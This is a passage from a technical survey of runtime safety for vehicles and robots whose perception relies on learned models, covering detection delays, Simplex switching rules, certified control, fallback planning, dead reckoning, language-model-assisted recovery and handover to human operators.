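The decision includes computing the score and choosing the fallback. Actuation is the time the brakes or steering take to respond, and the manoeuvre is what the fallback controller then does, such as stopping.

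The aircraft in the earlier example taxies at 5 m/s while a perception error turns it away from the centre line at 10 degrees a second. It reaches the runway edge, 6 m to the side, after 3.8 seconds. With an average detection delay of 2.1 seconds, and 0.4 seconds for decision and actuation, the brakes act when the aircraft is 2.7 m from the centre line. It then has to stop before it moves another 3.3 m sideways. But one delay in twenty is nearly twice the average, and in those cases the aircraft is already at the edge when the alarm sounds.

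In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) measured how often alarms come too late. They simulated a small car driving at about 3 m/s through crossing traffic, with one monitor that tracked distances and another that tracked how hard the controller was working to avoid the other vehicles. An alarm counted only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment at which braking could prevent the crash. Of 309 avoidable collisions, 78 had no alarm in time from either monitor. An alarm did sound in all 78, but it missed the deadline by a median of 0.05 seconds. If the evaluation had ignored timing, all 78 would have counted as successes.

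These monitors checked for collisions rather than perception errors, but the time limit works the same way for both. Small delays elsewhere in the loop also mattered. When Chahine and colleagues delayed the car's measurements by 0.1 seconds, the number of avoidable collisions rose from 309 to 969.

Computing the score can take a noticeable share of the time available. One version of Cai and Koutsoukos's monitor, which generated 20 variations of each image, took 75 milliseconds per frame, but a new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds. The version with a sliding window took about 2 milliseconds.

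### A robot that can pause and an aircraft on approach

Once the other terms are fixed, the limit on average delay determines how many false alarms the designer has to accept. Solving the delay formula for γ gives γ ≈ exp(D × delay). For a shift of one standard deviation at 10 frames a second, a limit of 1 second means a false alarm every 15 seconds, 2 seconds means one every 37 minutes, and 3 seconds means one every 91 hours. Each extra second of allowed delay makes false alarms about 150 times rarer.

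A slow robot can tolerate frequent false alarms because they interrupt it only briefly. If it pauses for 10 seconds at each one, the ten an hour that Kang and Seo allowed take up less than 3% of its time. At that false alarm rate, the formula gives a detection delay of 1.6 seconds, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 1.6 m. Pausing also gives the robot time to collect more evidence before it carries on.

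An aircraft cannot pause on approach. Suppose a camera guides it for the last three minutes before landing, and each alarm makes the crew abandon the landing and climb away. Ten false alarms an hour would interrupt 39% of approaches, and one an hour would interrupt about one in twenty. To interrupt only one in 10,000, the monitor would need a mean time between false alarms of 500 hours. The detection delay would then be 3.3 seconds, in which an aircraft flying at 70 m/s covers about 230 m. That delay may be acceptable high above the ground but too long just before touchdown.

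The aircraft therefore needs both rare false alarms and a short delay, which only a larger D can provide. A second, independent monitor as informative as the first would double D, because independent evidence adds, and halve the delay to about 1.7 seconds. The gain is smaller if fog affects both monitors' scores in the same way.

The designer can also set two thresholds on the same CUSUM total. The total reaches the lower threshold sooner, but also more often by chance, so crossing it can trigger a response that is easy to reverse, such as slowing the robot or telling the crew to check their other instruments. Only crossing the higher threshold would stop the robot or end the approach.

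## When switching to the fallback controller is safe

By the time the monitor detects a violation, the vehicle has been acting on wrong estimates for a while. The fallback controller has to keep the vehicle safe from whatever state it has reached, so the vehicle must leave enough room to recover even while everything seems to be working.

### The switching rule

In a Simplex architecture, a decision module chooses between the main controller and the fallback controller. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777 flies with a complex, highly optimised controller, and a second controller using the control laws of the older 747 keeps it within the limits of that simpler design.

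The rule for switching takes four steps:

1. The designers define the admissible states, which meet every safety limit. For a car, these might be all the states in which it is not touching anything.
2. They find the recovery set K. As *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it, the fallback controller can start from any state in K and keep the system in K from then on. Inertia makes K smaller than the set of admissible states. A car doing 20 m/s only 5 m behind a parked truck has not crashed yet, but braking can't save it.
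3. Every Δ seconds, the decision module works out which states the system could reach before the next decision.
4. If any of those states is outside K, the module switches to the fallback controller immediately.

The main controller may therefore continue from state x only if

Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ K

where Reach(x, Δ) contains every state the system could reach within Δ seconds. It has to allow for any command, because nobody has verified the main controller. A common shortcut is to shrink K by the greatest distance the system can move in one decision period. For a car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s with a decision every 0.1 seconds, that margin is 2 m.

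A perception violation requires a longer look ahead. Suppose the violation begins just after a decision and the monitor takes t_d seconds to raise the alarm. The decisions in between all use wrong estimates, so the car's safety depends on the last decision before the violation. That decision has to guarantee

Reach(x, Δ + t_d) ⊆ K

The brakes' response time adds to this in the same way. The module's estimate of x is accurate only to within the contract's error bound, so the condition must also hold for every state within that bound of the estimate.

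### A stopping-distance example

For a car whose fallback is to brake, K contains the states in which the gap to the nearest obstacle is longer than the braking distance. The braking distance is v²/(2a) at speed v and deceleration a, which gives 40 m at 20 m/s and 5 m/s². A detection delay of 2.1 seconds, the average in the earlier example with one false alarm an hour, adds 42 m.

| Delay before braking | Distance covered during the delay | Total distance needed |
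|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 40 m |
| 0.1 s | 2 m | 42 m |
| 2.1 s | 42 m | 82 m |
| 4 s | 80 m | 120 m |

The last row allows for occasional delays of nearly twice the average. The table assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. If faulty perception causes the controller to accelerate at 3 m/s² during a 2.1-second delay, the car reaches 26.3 m/s and needs 118 m in total. A simple, verified speed limiter would prevent this acceleration and keep the requirement at 82 m.

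The same calculation gives a maximum safe speed. If the car has a clear distance D ahead and a total delay L, it can stop in time at any speed up to

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

With 60 m of clear road, the limit is 24.5 m/s without any delay and 16.2 m/s with a delay of 2.1 seconds.

### The switch depends on the estimate it should question

All of these calculations use the gap to the obstacle, which the car gets from perception. If a truck is parked 70 m ahead and the camera shows an empty road, the decision module will calculate that the car is well inside K and leave the main controller in charge. The car will then hit the truck even if both controllers and the switching rule are correct.

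Most Simplex designs do not address this problem. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a framework for programming robots, assumes that the state estimators are accurate within known bounds. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback controller. They used neural networks to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. However, checking where a command will lead still requires knowing the aircraft's current positions.

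Jackson and colleagues explain the difficulty in terms of the trusted base, the part of a system that has to be right for the safety argument to hold. Simplex takes the main controller out of the trusted base but leaves perception in it. In a self-driving car, perception is more complicated and error-prone than control, so the least reliable part is still trusted.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still proposes Simplex as the runtime layer, even for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. It adds that a perception component should explicitly report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that later components don't treat a guess as fact. A network that is confidently wrong would not make such a report, so the decision module also needs evidence from other sources.

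### A lidar detector with a provable range

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the decision module its own obstacle detector. They reviewed four fatal crashes of cars under automated control, and in each the system had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored it. Their design guards against only this kind of perception error.

Avoiding a collision takes less information than driving. The car has to detect how far away an object is and which stretch of road it blocks, but it doesn't have to classify the object as a truck or a wall. It can therefore use Depth Clustering, a geometric algorithm with no learned parts.

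A lidar sends out a column of beams at different angles. On a flat road, the lower beams hit the ground at increasing distances, and a line from each hit to the next is level. The algorithm reports an obstacle where the slope of this line changes by more than 10 degrees. If two neighbouring beams hit an upright surface, the algorithm is certain to detect it. The line between those two hits is vertical, so the slope changes from 0 to 90 degrees in at most two steps. At least one of those steps must be 45 degrees or more.

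The beams spread out with distance, so an obstacle farther away has to be taller to be sure of detection. Bansal and colleagues simplified the exact result to a straight line. The algorithm always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and how high it sits on the car. The proof has conditions. Every beam that hits something solid must return a signal, at least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle, and the obstacle must be wide enough, which at 75 m means 17 cm for the lidar they analysed. It also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. Later steps, which filter out noise and draw a boundary around each object, remain unproved.

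The decision module compares the two sets of detections. If the lidar detector finds an obstacle that the main system has missed, and the car could hit it before stopping, the module brakes. One scan is enough, so the module doesn't wait 2.1 seconds to accumulate evidence.

In the simulation, the obstacle was the back of a car, 0.75 m high. With braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the safe speed was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. That speed corresponds to a guaranteed detection range of only about 21 m, although the lidar could reach 100 m. The delay was optimistic, because the slowest measured runs of the safety software add up to 0.048 seconds. If the car must also wait up to 0.1 seconds for the next scan, the safe speed falls to 16.7 m/s.

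Bansal and colleagues simulated 80 combinations of speed and distance, ten times each, and hid the obstacle from the main system. Below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked immediately. Some of these runs still crashed because the obstacle was too close for any car to stop. Above that speed, the design crashed more often than the car that braked immediately.

They also ran the detector on recordings from Waymo's cars. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles on a possible collision course. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to one vehicle that the software had split in two, so they counted no obstacles as missed. But the recordings came from only 16 scenes, all in clear weather, and successive frames often show the same vehicle.

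Fog violates the condition that every lidar beam returns. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The simulated lidar would reach 10 m in haze, lowering the safe speed to 12.1 m/s, and 1 m in dense fog, lowering it to 3.6 m/s. To apply these limits, the car needs a measurement of its current lidar range, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other work.

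The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, which excludes a car that pulls out from a side street. If a deer jumps in front of the car and only the lidar detects it, the module brakes. As soon as the main system also detects the deer, the module hands back control, even if the car then hits the deer. The designers accept this because the module can't determine whether swerving or braking would cause a worse crash.

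### Letting the verified layer use learned outputs

A car whose detector has no lane information will sometimes brake for a vehicle parked beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by giving the verified layer the lane boundaries that the learned system had detected. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in the next lane and doesn't respond to anything farther to the side.

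Safety engineers normally forbid a verified component to rely on an unverified one. Bansal and colleagues work out when it is acceptable by drawing the software as a graph, with an arrow wherever a fault in one function can spread to another. Whether the checker may use a learned output depends on how it connects to the learned obstacle detector:

- It may use an output with no path of arrows to or from the obstacle detector. They put lane detection in this group.
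- It may not use an output that feeds the obstacle detector, such as a preprocessed image, because a single fault could then disable both the detector and its checker.
- They also exclude outputs that depend on the obstacle detector, such as a planned path. These would create a loop that their analysis doesn't cover.

The paper's theorem states that a missed obstacle can't cause a crash if the car detects the lanes correctly. The paper argues that the car needs correct lane detection in any case, much as every Simplex design needs working brakes.

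The argument is weaker when both functions fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes a crash by itself, f₂ the probability that an unchecked missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault also misleads the checker. When both faults are present, the probability of a crash is

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ for the learned system alone
- f₁ for Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for Synergistic Simplex

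With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, these are 92%, 20% and 56%. Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk as marginal, which is true only if joint faults are rare or seldom cause the checker to give a wrong result. In their experiments, one network, TransFuser++, produced both the lane and obstacle outputs from the same sensors. The graph treats these outputs as independent because neither is an input to the other, but glare on the camera could corrupt both.

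The design was tested in the CARLA driving simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic. The learned system failed to react to a stationary obstacle, which stood either in the car's lane or in the next one. Each system ran ten times per scenario.

| System | Runs with a collision, obstacle in lane | Routes finished, obstacle in next lane | Average time for finished routes |
|---|---|---|---|
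| Learned system alone | 10 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

Lane information removed most of the unnecessary stops, although the car was still slower than without a checker. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, neither system with a checker finished the route, because each run ended when the car stopped.

It can help if the verified layer reports the missed obstacle back to the planner, so that the planner can propose a new path. The verified layer then brakes only if that path is also unsafe. In a separate test with a different simulator and planner, the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. The planner had to begin changing lanes before the car came within braking distance.

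### Making the main system prove its case

Jackson and colleagues doubt that a monitor with its own simplified perception can be good enough. They list three properties that it needs:

- Verifiable: it is simple enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- Tolerant: it intervenes only when carrying on would be dangerous.
- Sensitive: it prevents collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

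Any one of these properties is easy to achieve on its own. A monitor can be perfectly sensitive by never letting the car move, or perfectly tolerant by never intervening. Being both requires good perception, which is too complex to verify. In falling snow, for example, a simple lidar monitor that brakes for a few close reflections will stop for snowflakes, but one that waits for many may miss a motorcycle. Software that can distinguish snowflakes from a motorcycle is harder to verify.

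This is a judgement about current technology, not a theorem. In an earlier version of the paper, Chow, Richmond and colleagues wrote that conventional monitors fail to meet all three requirements. Jackson and colleagues say only that such monitors are unlikely to meet all three, and they accept that a monitor can be useful without doing so. For example, automatic emergency braking often acts too late to prevent a crash but can make it less severe.

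Perception Simplex is a partial counterexample, since narrowing the task to obstacle detection made a proof possible. However, it was not very tolerant, finishing only one route in ten when there was an obstacle in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex became more tolerant by relying on an unverified lane detector. Both results fit Jackson and colleagues' argument.

Their own solution, certified control, requires the main system to prove that its next action is safe. The main system sends a certificate of selected sensor readings with each proposed action. The sensors digitally sign these readings so that the main system can't alter them. A monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence for its safety is insufficient. The monitor can be small because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

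To drive straight ahead, the car submits a set of lidar points, each showing that a beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor makes three checks:

- Distance: every point is at least a stopping distance away.
- Spread: the points reach across the whole width and height of the lane.
- Density: no gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set size.

If all three succeed, no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance, even if the perception software makes mistakes. The main system may use any software to leave out reflections from snow. If it also wrongly leaves out a fallen branch, the missing points create a gap and the certificate fails.

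The monitor took 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that filtered the snow and built the certificate. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand. Their driving tests used an earlier version of the code, which left slightly more work to the monitor but made the same checks. They ran it on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The car could drive on through the confetti, and the monitor rejected certificates that left out the cables. These trials show that the idea works on a small scale, but not how often a real car would stop in a snowstorm.

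Certified control intervenes when evidence is missing, so a bug in the certificate software can stop a car on an empty road. Heavy snow can do the same if too few points remain. The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it may accept a certificate when a tall but very thin object is in the way. The main system must also be able to justify its actions, and a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may be unable to produce the necessary evidence.

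### A runtime assurance test on a taxiing aircraft

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a test of the Simplex approach on an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. The task came from Boeing, whose TaxiNet network for it estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centre line.

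The test design followed an industry standard for bounding the behaviour of complex functions in unmanned aircraft. Conventional software estimated the distance from the centre line in three ways:

- A satellite monitor added up the velocities from a GPS receiver. It was the preferred source.
- A vision monitor looked for the centre line with ordinary edge and pattern detection.
- An inertial monitor added up measured accelerations when neither of the others was available.

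A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence. The decision module then issued a normal, slow or halt command, depending on where the aircraft was and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty. It also enlarges the recovery set, since halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

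To make the network fail, Cofer's team trained one version only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. In the runs Cofer shows, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The slides don't give the number of runs or a failure rate, so the test shows that the parts work together but not how reliably.

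The monitors also depended on each other. The vision monitor periodically reset the satellite monitor's position, and the inertial monitor started from the better of their two estimates. If the vision monitor mistook another painted line for the centre line, all three could have the same error. Cofer raises the more general question of whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for a runway with a known map and a painted line, but city streets are much harder.

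### Returning to the main controller

Desai and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that existing runtime assurance systems had no principled way to switch back from the fallback controller. Returning control to the primary controller as soon as the state is safe again works badly. For example, a car that brakes when the gap falls below 42 m and resumes when it exceeds 42 m may alternate between the two controllers several times a second.

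The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter condition for returning than for leaving. In SOTER, the fallback controller has to bring the robot into a smaller region, well inside the safe one, before the main controller resumes. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) defines such a region with a Lyapunov function V, which measures the distance from the target state. The recovery set contains the states with V(x) ≤ c, and the main controller resumes only when

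V(x) ≤ αc

for some α between 0 and 1. In that paper V grows with the square of the distance, so with α = 0.25 the system has to come within half the distance at which the recovery set ends.

A second remedy is a minimum dwell time. Two controllers can each be stable and still make the system unstable if it switches between them too quickly, because each switch may undo what the previous controller achieved. For example, if each switch can double the tracking error and the active controller halves it every second, the system needs to stay with each controller for more than a second on average to guarantee that the error shrinks. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore keeps the fallback controller active until the system has had time to settle.

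*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) blends the two controllers' commands with adjustable weights to avoid sudden changes. This suits perception failures poorly because the main controller's wrong estimates still affect the steering as long as it has any weight, and a proof about the fallback controller alone doesn't cover the mixture.

Hysteresis and dwell times ensure that the vehicle is in a good state when the main controller resumes, which is enough if the main controller was the problem. After a perception failure, switching back also requires evidence that perception is working again. For example, an aircraft that has stopped safely in fog is deep inside its recovery set, but its camera is no more reliable than before.

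The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of recovery because OOD scores and failure predictors miss many errors. Waiting longer adds little evidence when the camera is stationary, since it keeps producing nearly the same image. In Cofer's design, a separate monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, and the aircraft uses the result to recover from a slow or halt command. A stronger condition would require proof from a trusted source that the error has stayed within its bound for several seconds.

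In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) retrain a neural controller during operation so that it is safer when it resumes control. Retraining a perception network this way would require correct labels, which a vehicle rarely has when its perception fails.

The monitor could also miss a violation each time the vehicle returns to camera steering. If the monitor misses 5% of violations and the vehicle resumes camera steering ten times in the same fog, with a new violation each time, the chance of at least one miss is 40%, assuming independent misses. The conformal guarantee that Sinha and colleagues use doesn't cover the later violations, because they calibrated the threshold on the first violation in each run.

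The taxiing aircraft therefore never switches back from the fallback controller during a run. This keeps the safety argument simple, but a single false alarm then ends the trip. That may be acceptable for a delivery robot that someone can restart, but a car in a motorway lane needs a fallback that can do more than stop.

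## Controlling the vehicle after its perception has failed

A fallback controller is useless if it needs the estimate that has just failed. When a car's camera loses the lane markings, even a carefully verified controller cannot bring the car to the roadside if it takes the distance to those markings as input. Engineers therefore design a fallback around the measurements that are still available after the failure.

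### What the vehicle can still measure

Sinha and colleagues call these the fallback measurement y and write it as a known function of the true state:

y = g(x)

For the taxiing aircraft, y is the speed from its encoders. For a drone, it might be tilt and velocity. The paper assumes that y stays accurate whatever happens to the camera, but that it is not enough to work out the full state, which is why the vehicle needs the camera.

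No controller can keep a vehicle safe from every starting state without knowing where the vehicle is. It can often do so from a smaller set of states, the recovery set X_R. In the definition that Sinha and colleagues use, there must be a rule π that turns the fallback measurement into a command such that

f(x, π(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R

for every state x in X_R and every disturbance w, such as wind, within a known range. This is the definition of an invariant set with one extra restriction, which is that π receives only g(x). A drone standing on the ground with its motors off meets it, and so does a stopped aircraft with its brakes on. A drone hovering near a wall does not. Its remaining sensors show how fast the wind is pushing it but not how close the wall is, so small drifts can add up until it hits the wall.

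### Keeping a way out open

The vehicle also has to reach the recovery set. The method that Sinha and colleagues propose, Fallback-Safe MPC, builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several seconds ahead at each time step, carries out only the first command and then plans again. Their controller makes two plans at every step:

- The normal plan uses the camera's estimate and pursues the task.
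- The fallback plan uses only y and has to end in the recovery set within a fixed number of steps.

The fallback plan must keep the vehicle within its safety limits throughout, for every true position that the current estimate and error bound allow and every disturbance in the range. The two plans must also begin with the same command.

Suppose the alarm comes at step 11. At step 10, when the estimate was still good, the vehicle carried out the first command of that step's fallback plan, which was the same in both plans. It now ignores the estimate from step 11 and continues with the fallback plan's second command.

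Sinha and colleagues prove that this keeps the vehicle inside its safety limits both before and after the alarm if three conditions hold. At the start, the controller must find a valid pair of plans and the monitor must not raise an alarm. The error must also stay within its bound at every step before the alarm. The main step of the proof shows that the controller always has a fallback plan, because it can take the previous one, drop the command it has just carried out and add one step of π at the end.

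The third condition requires that no violation occur before the alarm. If the estimate is already 3 m off when the drone makes its last fallback plan, the plan may end 3 m from the landing site. Calibrating the alarm limits how often this happens, but a monitor that needs two seconds to accumulate evidence would break the condition every time a violation began suddenly.

The calculation is exact for vehicles with linear dynamics. For other vehicles, Sinha and colleagues use a random sample of the possible paths instead of the full set, so a rare combination of wind and estimation error could take the vehicle somewhere the plan did not account for.

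*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes reactive methods, which respond after the system recognises a fault, from proactive methods, which keep options open for several possible futures. The paper found that designers mostly handle internal faults reactively and plan proactively for the behaviour of other road users. Fallback-Safe MPC plans proactively for an internal fault, because by the time the camera has failed it may be too late to find a safe manoeuvre.

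### An aborted landing and a road crossing

Sinha and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. Its internal sensors measure tilt and velocity. A camera system locates the drone to within a box 10 cm wide, but after the camera system fails, it reports random positions. Wind can push the drone along at about 0.33 m/s. The drone has a monitor that detects failures perfectly, so these simulations test the planning and not the detection.

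In the first simulation, the drone tried to land using its camera, which failed after 1.5 seconds. The recovery rule was to stay level and climb, and the recovery set contained the states high enough for this to be safe. The drone with a fallback plan abandoned the landing and flew away. A drone whose planner made only one plan and assumed the camera always worked crashed into the ground. Climbing counts as safe here because the simulation has no obstacles in the air and no battery limit.

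In the second, the drone had to fly to a point in the air while staying inside a box. Without its camera it could not determine its distance from the edges, so its recovery was to land. A 2 m wide strip of ground between the drone and its goal represented a busy road, where it was not allowed to land. The recovery set therefore had two separate parts, one on each side of the road. The drone kept a landing plan for the near side, slowed down as it approached the road, and crossed only when it had found a landing plan that reached the far side.

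The comparison drone flew normally and looked for a landing plan only after the failure, using its last good position. That position was accurate, but the drone could not land safely from there at its speed, and it came down on the road.

The simulations are illustrations and don't measure failure rates, and the planners in the comparison were deliberately naive. The road crossing still shows a drawback of the guarantee, since the drone had to slow down while its camera was working perfectly.

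### Other responses and what they rely on

| Response to the alarm | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Braking to a stop | Room to stop, and a place where nothing will hit the stopped vehicle |
| Dead reckoning | A recent good position and a short manoeuvre |
| Driving slowly on a remaining sensor | A sensor that the same cause has not affected |
| A second complete perception system | Knowing which system is right |
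| Advice from a language model | Time to wait for it, and usually a known position |
| Human takeover | A person who can see the scene and act in time |

Most designs use braking as the first response. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), the robot first tries to stop, then to back up to a state where it had safe options, then to plan again with more candidates, and finally asks a person for help. The paper can treat braking as always available only because it assumes engineers have verified braking for every state in which the robot operates. It also recommends that designers report how often a robot uses each response, alongside its collision rate.

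The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that cutting the power may make a robot drop its load or fall over. A walking robot in mid-stride and a drone in the air both need active control to stop safely.

### Dead reckoning

Even braking to a stop takes a few seconds, and the vehicle has to steer during that time. It can steer by dead reckoning, which estimates its current position by adding its measured movements to its last known position. Each measurement has some error, and these errors accumulate in the estimate.

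Suppose a car's camera fails at v = 20 m/s on a straight road. The last good estimate of its sideways position was off by e₀ = 0.2 m and that of its heading by θ₀ = 0.5 degrees. Its gyroscope, which measures turning, drifts by ω = 0.1 degrees per second. If all the errors point the same way, the sideways error after t seconds at constant speed is

e(t) = e₀ + vθ₀t + ½vωt²

with the angles in radians. The last term grows with the square of time, because a steady drift in heading turns the car further and further off course.

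| Manoeuvre | Time | Distance | Sideways error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at 20 m/s | 4 s | 80 m | 1.2 m |
| Continue at 20 m/s | 10 s | 200 m | 3.7 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 4 s | 40 m | 0.6 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 10 s | 100 m | 1.7 m |

A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. At constant speed it could leave the lane in just under three seconds. Braking keeps it in the lane only if it is hard, but gentle braking gives the drivers behind more time to react.

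A drone has no wheels to measure its speed, so it must integrate its measured acceleration twice to get its position. A constant error of 0.05 m/s² in that measurement becomes a position error of 0.4 m after 4 seconds and 3.6 m after 12 seconds.

*Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (Zhang and Jiao, 2026) tests what a drone should do after it loses its camera images. The simulated drone followed a circle of 1 m radius at about 0.19 m/s and lost its images either for 8 seconds or for as long as it was inside a dark zone 1.35 m long. When the images stopped, the drone could not determine which kind of failure had occurred. The table gives the number of flights, out of 96 for each kind of failure, in which the drone completed its route and had a correct estimate of its position at the end.

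| Response | 8-second blackout | Dark zone |
|---|---|---|
| Hover and wait | 93 | 0 |
| Continue as planned | 70 | 69 |
| Back up, then decide | 93 | 85 |

A drone that hovers in the dark zone never leaves it, so it could not complete the task. In 13 of those 96 flights it also failed outright, for example by drifting more than 2 m from its intended position. Hovering blind was safe enough for 8 seconds but not for the roughly 20 seconds left in the flight, so it was not a recovery set.

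In the successful method, the drone brakes and then retraces its path for about half a metre. If the images return, the drone has found the edge of a dark zone and can cross it in one go. If they don't, it holds its position for 6 seconds and then continues. In the version in the table, the drone could also correct its position using a map it had built before the failure. Without the map, it completed 70 flights through the dark zone, about as many as the drone that simply continued.

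Stopping helped because the camera came back to a view it had already seen, which let the software remove more than 90% of the accumulated position error. The error grew at nearly the same rate whether the drone moved or not. A similar approach worked on a ground robot in *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026). When the robot lost the line it was following, it turned on the spot or used its camera to track its way back, and found the line again in 86.6% of 119 cases, typically in about 3 seconds.

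Both results concern failures that are easy to notice. Zhang and Jiao's drone stopped receiving images, and the ground robot could no longer detect its line, although its camera still worked. A network that outputs a wrong position with high confidence gives no such signal when it fails or when it recovers.

### Driving on with what still works

If a lidar or radar still works, the car may be able to continue at a lower speed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that engineers should give this reduced mode its own explicit limits rather than treat it as normal operation with lower performance. One such limit is the highest speed at which the car can still stop within the remaining sensor's range. With a range of 10 m, braking at 5 m/s² and a delay of half a second, that speed is 7.8 m/s.

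A lidar measures the distance to a traffic light but not its colour, so a car that relies on it has to avoid junctions with lights or treat every light as red. On a motorway, a car travelling at 7.8 m/s is also a hazard to the traffic behind it.

The most demanding option is a fail-operational design, in which the vehicle carries enough spare equipment to keep driving normally for a while. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, observe that most automated cars are instead fail-safe, which means they switch to a safe state such as an emergency stop. They argue that this is inadequate at high speed on a motorway, where no safe state may be immediately available. A driverless car also cannot hand control to a human driver.

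Their own monitor, tested on a model car in a laboratory, compares the objects that a camera network and a lidar network detect in the area the car is about to enter. With only two sources, a disagreement does not show which network is wrong, and the car needs that information to keep driving.

### Asking a language model

Some anomalies require judgement more than a fixed response. For example, a drone may have an accurate position estimate but detect a fire at its landing site. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to choose what to do in such cases. A fast detector compares a description of the scene with descriptions from earlier flights. If it finds nothing similar, it sends the scene to the language model, which decides whether to continue or which of several recovery sets to head for.

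The model takes time to answer, and a moving drone may lose some of its options while it waits. The planner, AESOP, therefore keeps one path to each recovery set and makes the paths identical for as long as the model may take to answer. The drone can fly this shared stretch and then follow the branch the model selects. In practice, it slows down and descends while it waits.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the model had up to 1.5 seconds to choose a recovery set. AESOP always reached the chosen set, Fallback-Safe MPC reached it in 23% of scenarios, and a planner that looked for a path only after the alarm reached it in 15%. The low figure for Fallback-Safe MPC is consistent with its theorem, which guarantees only that one recovery set stays within reach, not necessarily the one the model picks.

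These percentages also don't measure whether the model chose well. In a separate test on written descriptions of flights, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. When the team queried the models from a real drone's computer, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9, long enough for a drone flying at 2.5 m/s to travel 47 m. Newer models may be faster, but the planner has to allow for the longest response time it might face, including network delays.

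*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) moves the slow model queries to before the alarm. During normal flight, a vision-language model identifies possible landing sites, such as empty flat roofs, which takes about 6 seconds per query. A language model lists the dangers to expect in the area, which takes between 4 and 16 seconds. The drone stores the results. After an alarm, it only has to check places against the stored dangers, which takes about 0.01 seconds, and plan a path, which takes about 1.3 seconds.

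Neither method replaces a fallback for a vehicle that has lost track of its position. AESOP plans from a known state, and in the hardware test by Ganai and colleagues, external motion-capture cameras located the drone throughout. Without them, a drone whose own position estimate failed could not reliably reach the good roofs on its list.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) applies the idea to ships. A vision-language model chooses among numbered manoeuvres drawn on the camera image, and the ship holds its position if the answer is unusable. The model acts only after a separate monitor raises an alert, so it cannot help with a failure the monitor misses. Holding position against wind and current also requires an estimate of the ship's position.

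### Handing over to a person

A human driver or remote operator can supply knowledge that the vehicle lacks, but only after a delay. *Physical AI* notes that if this delay is longer than the remaining safety margin, the robot needs a safe way to wait. If a car is moving at 20 m/s and its perception last showed 60 m of clear road, it will reach unobserved road in 3 seconds. An operator who takes 10 seconds to understand the scene would take over after the car had travelled 200 m. A moving car therefore needs a fallback that works without a human, who can take over afterwards.

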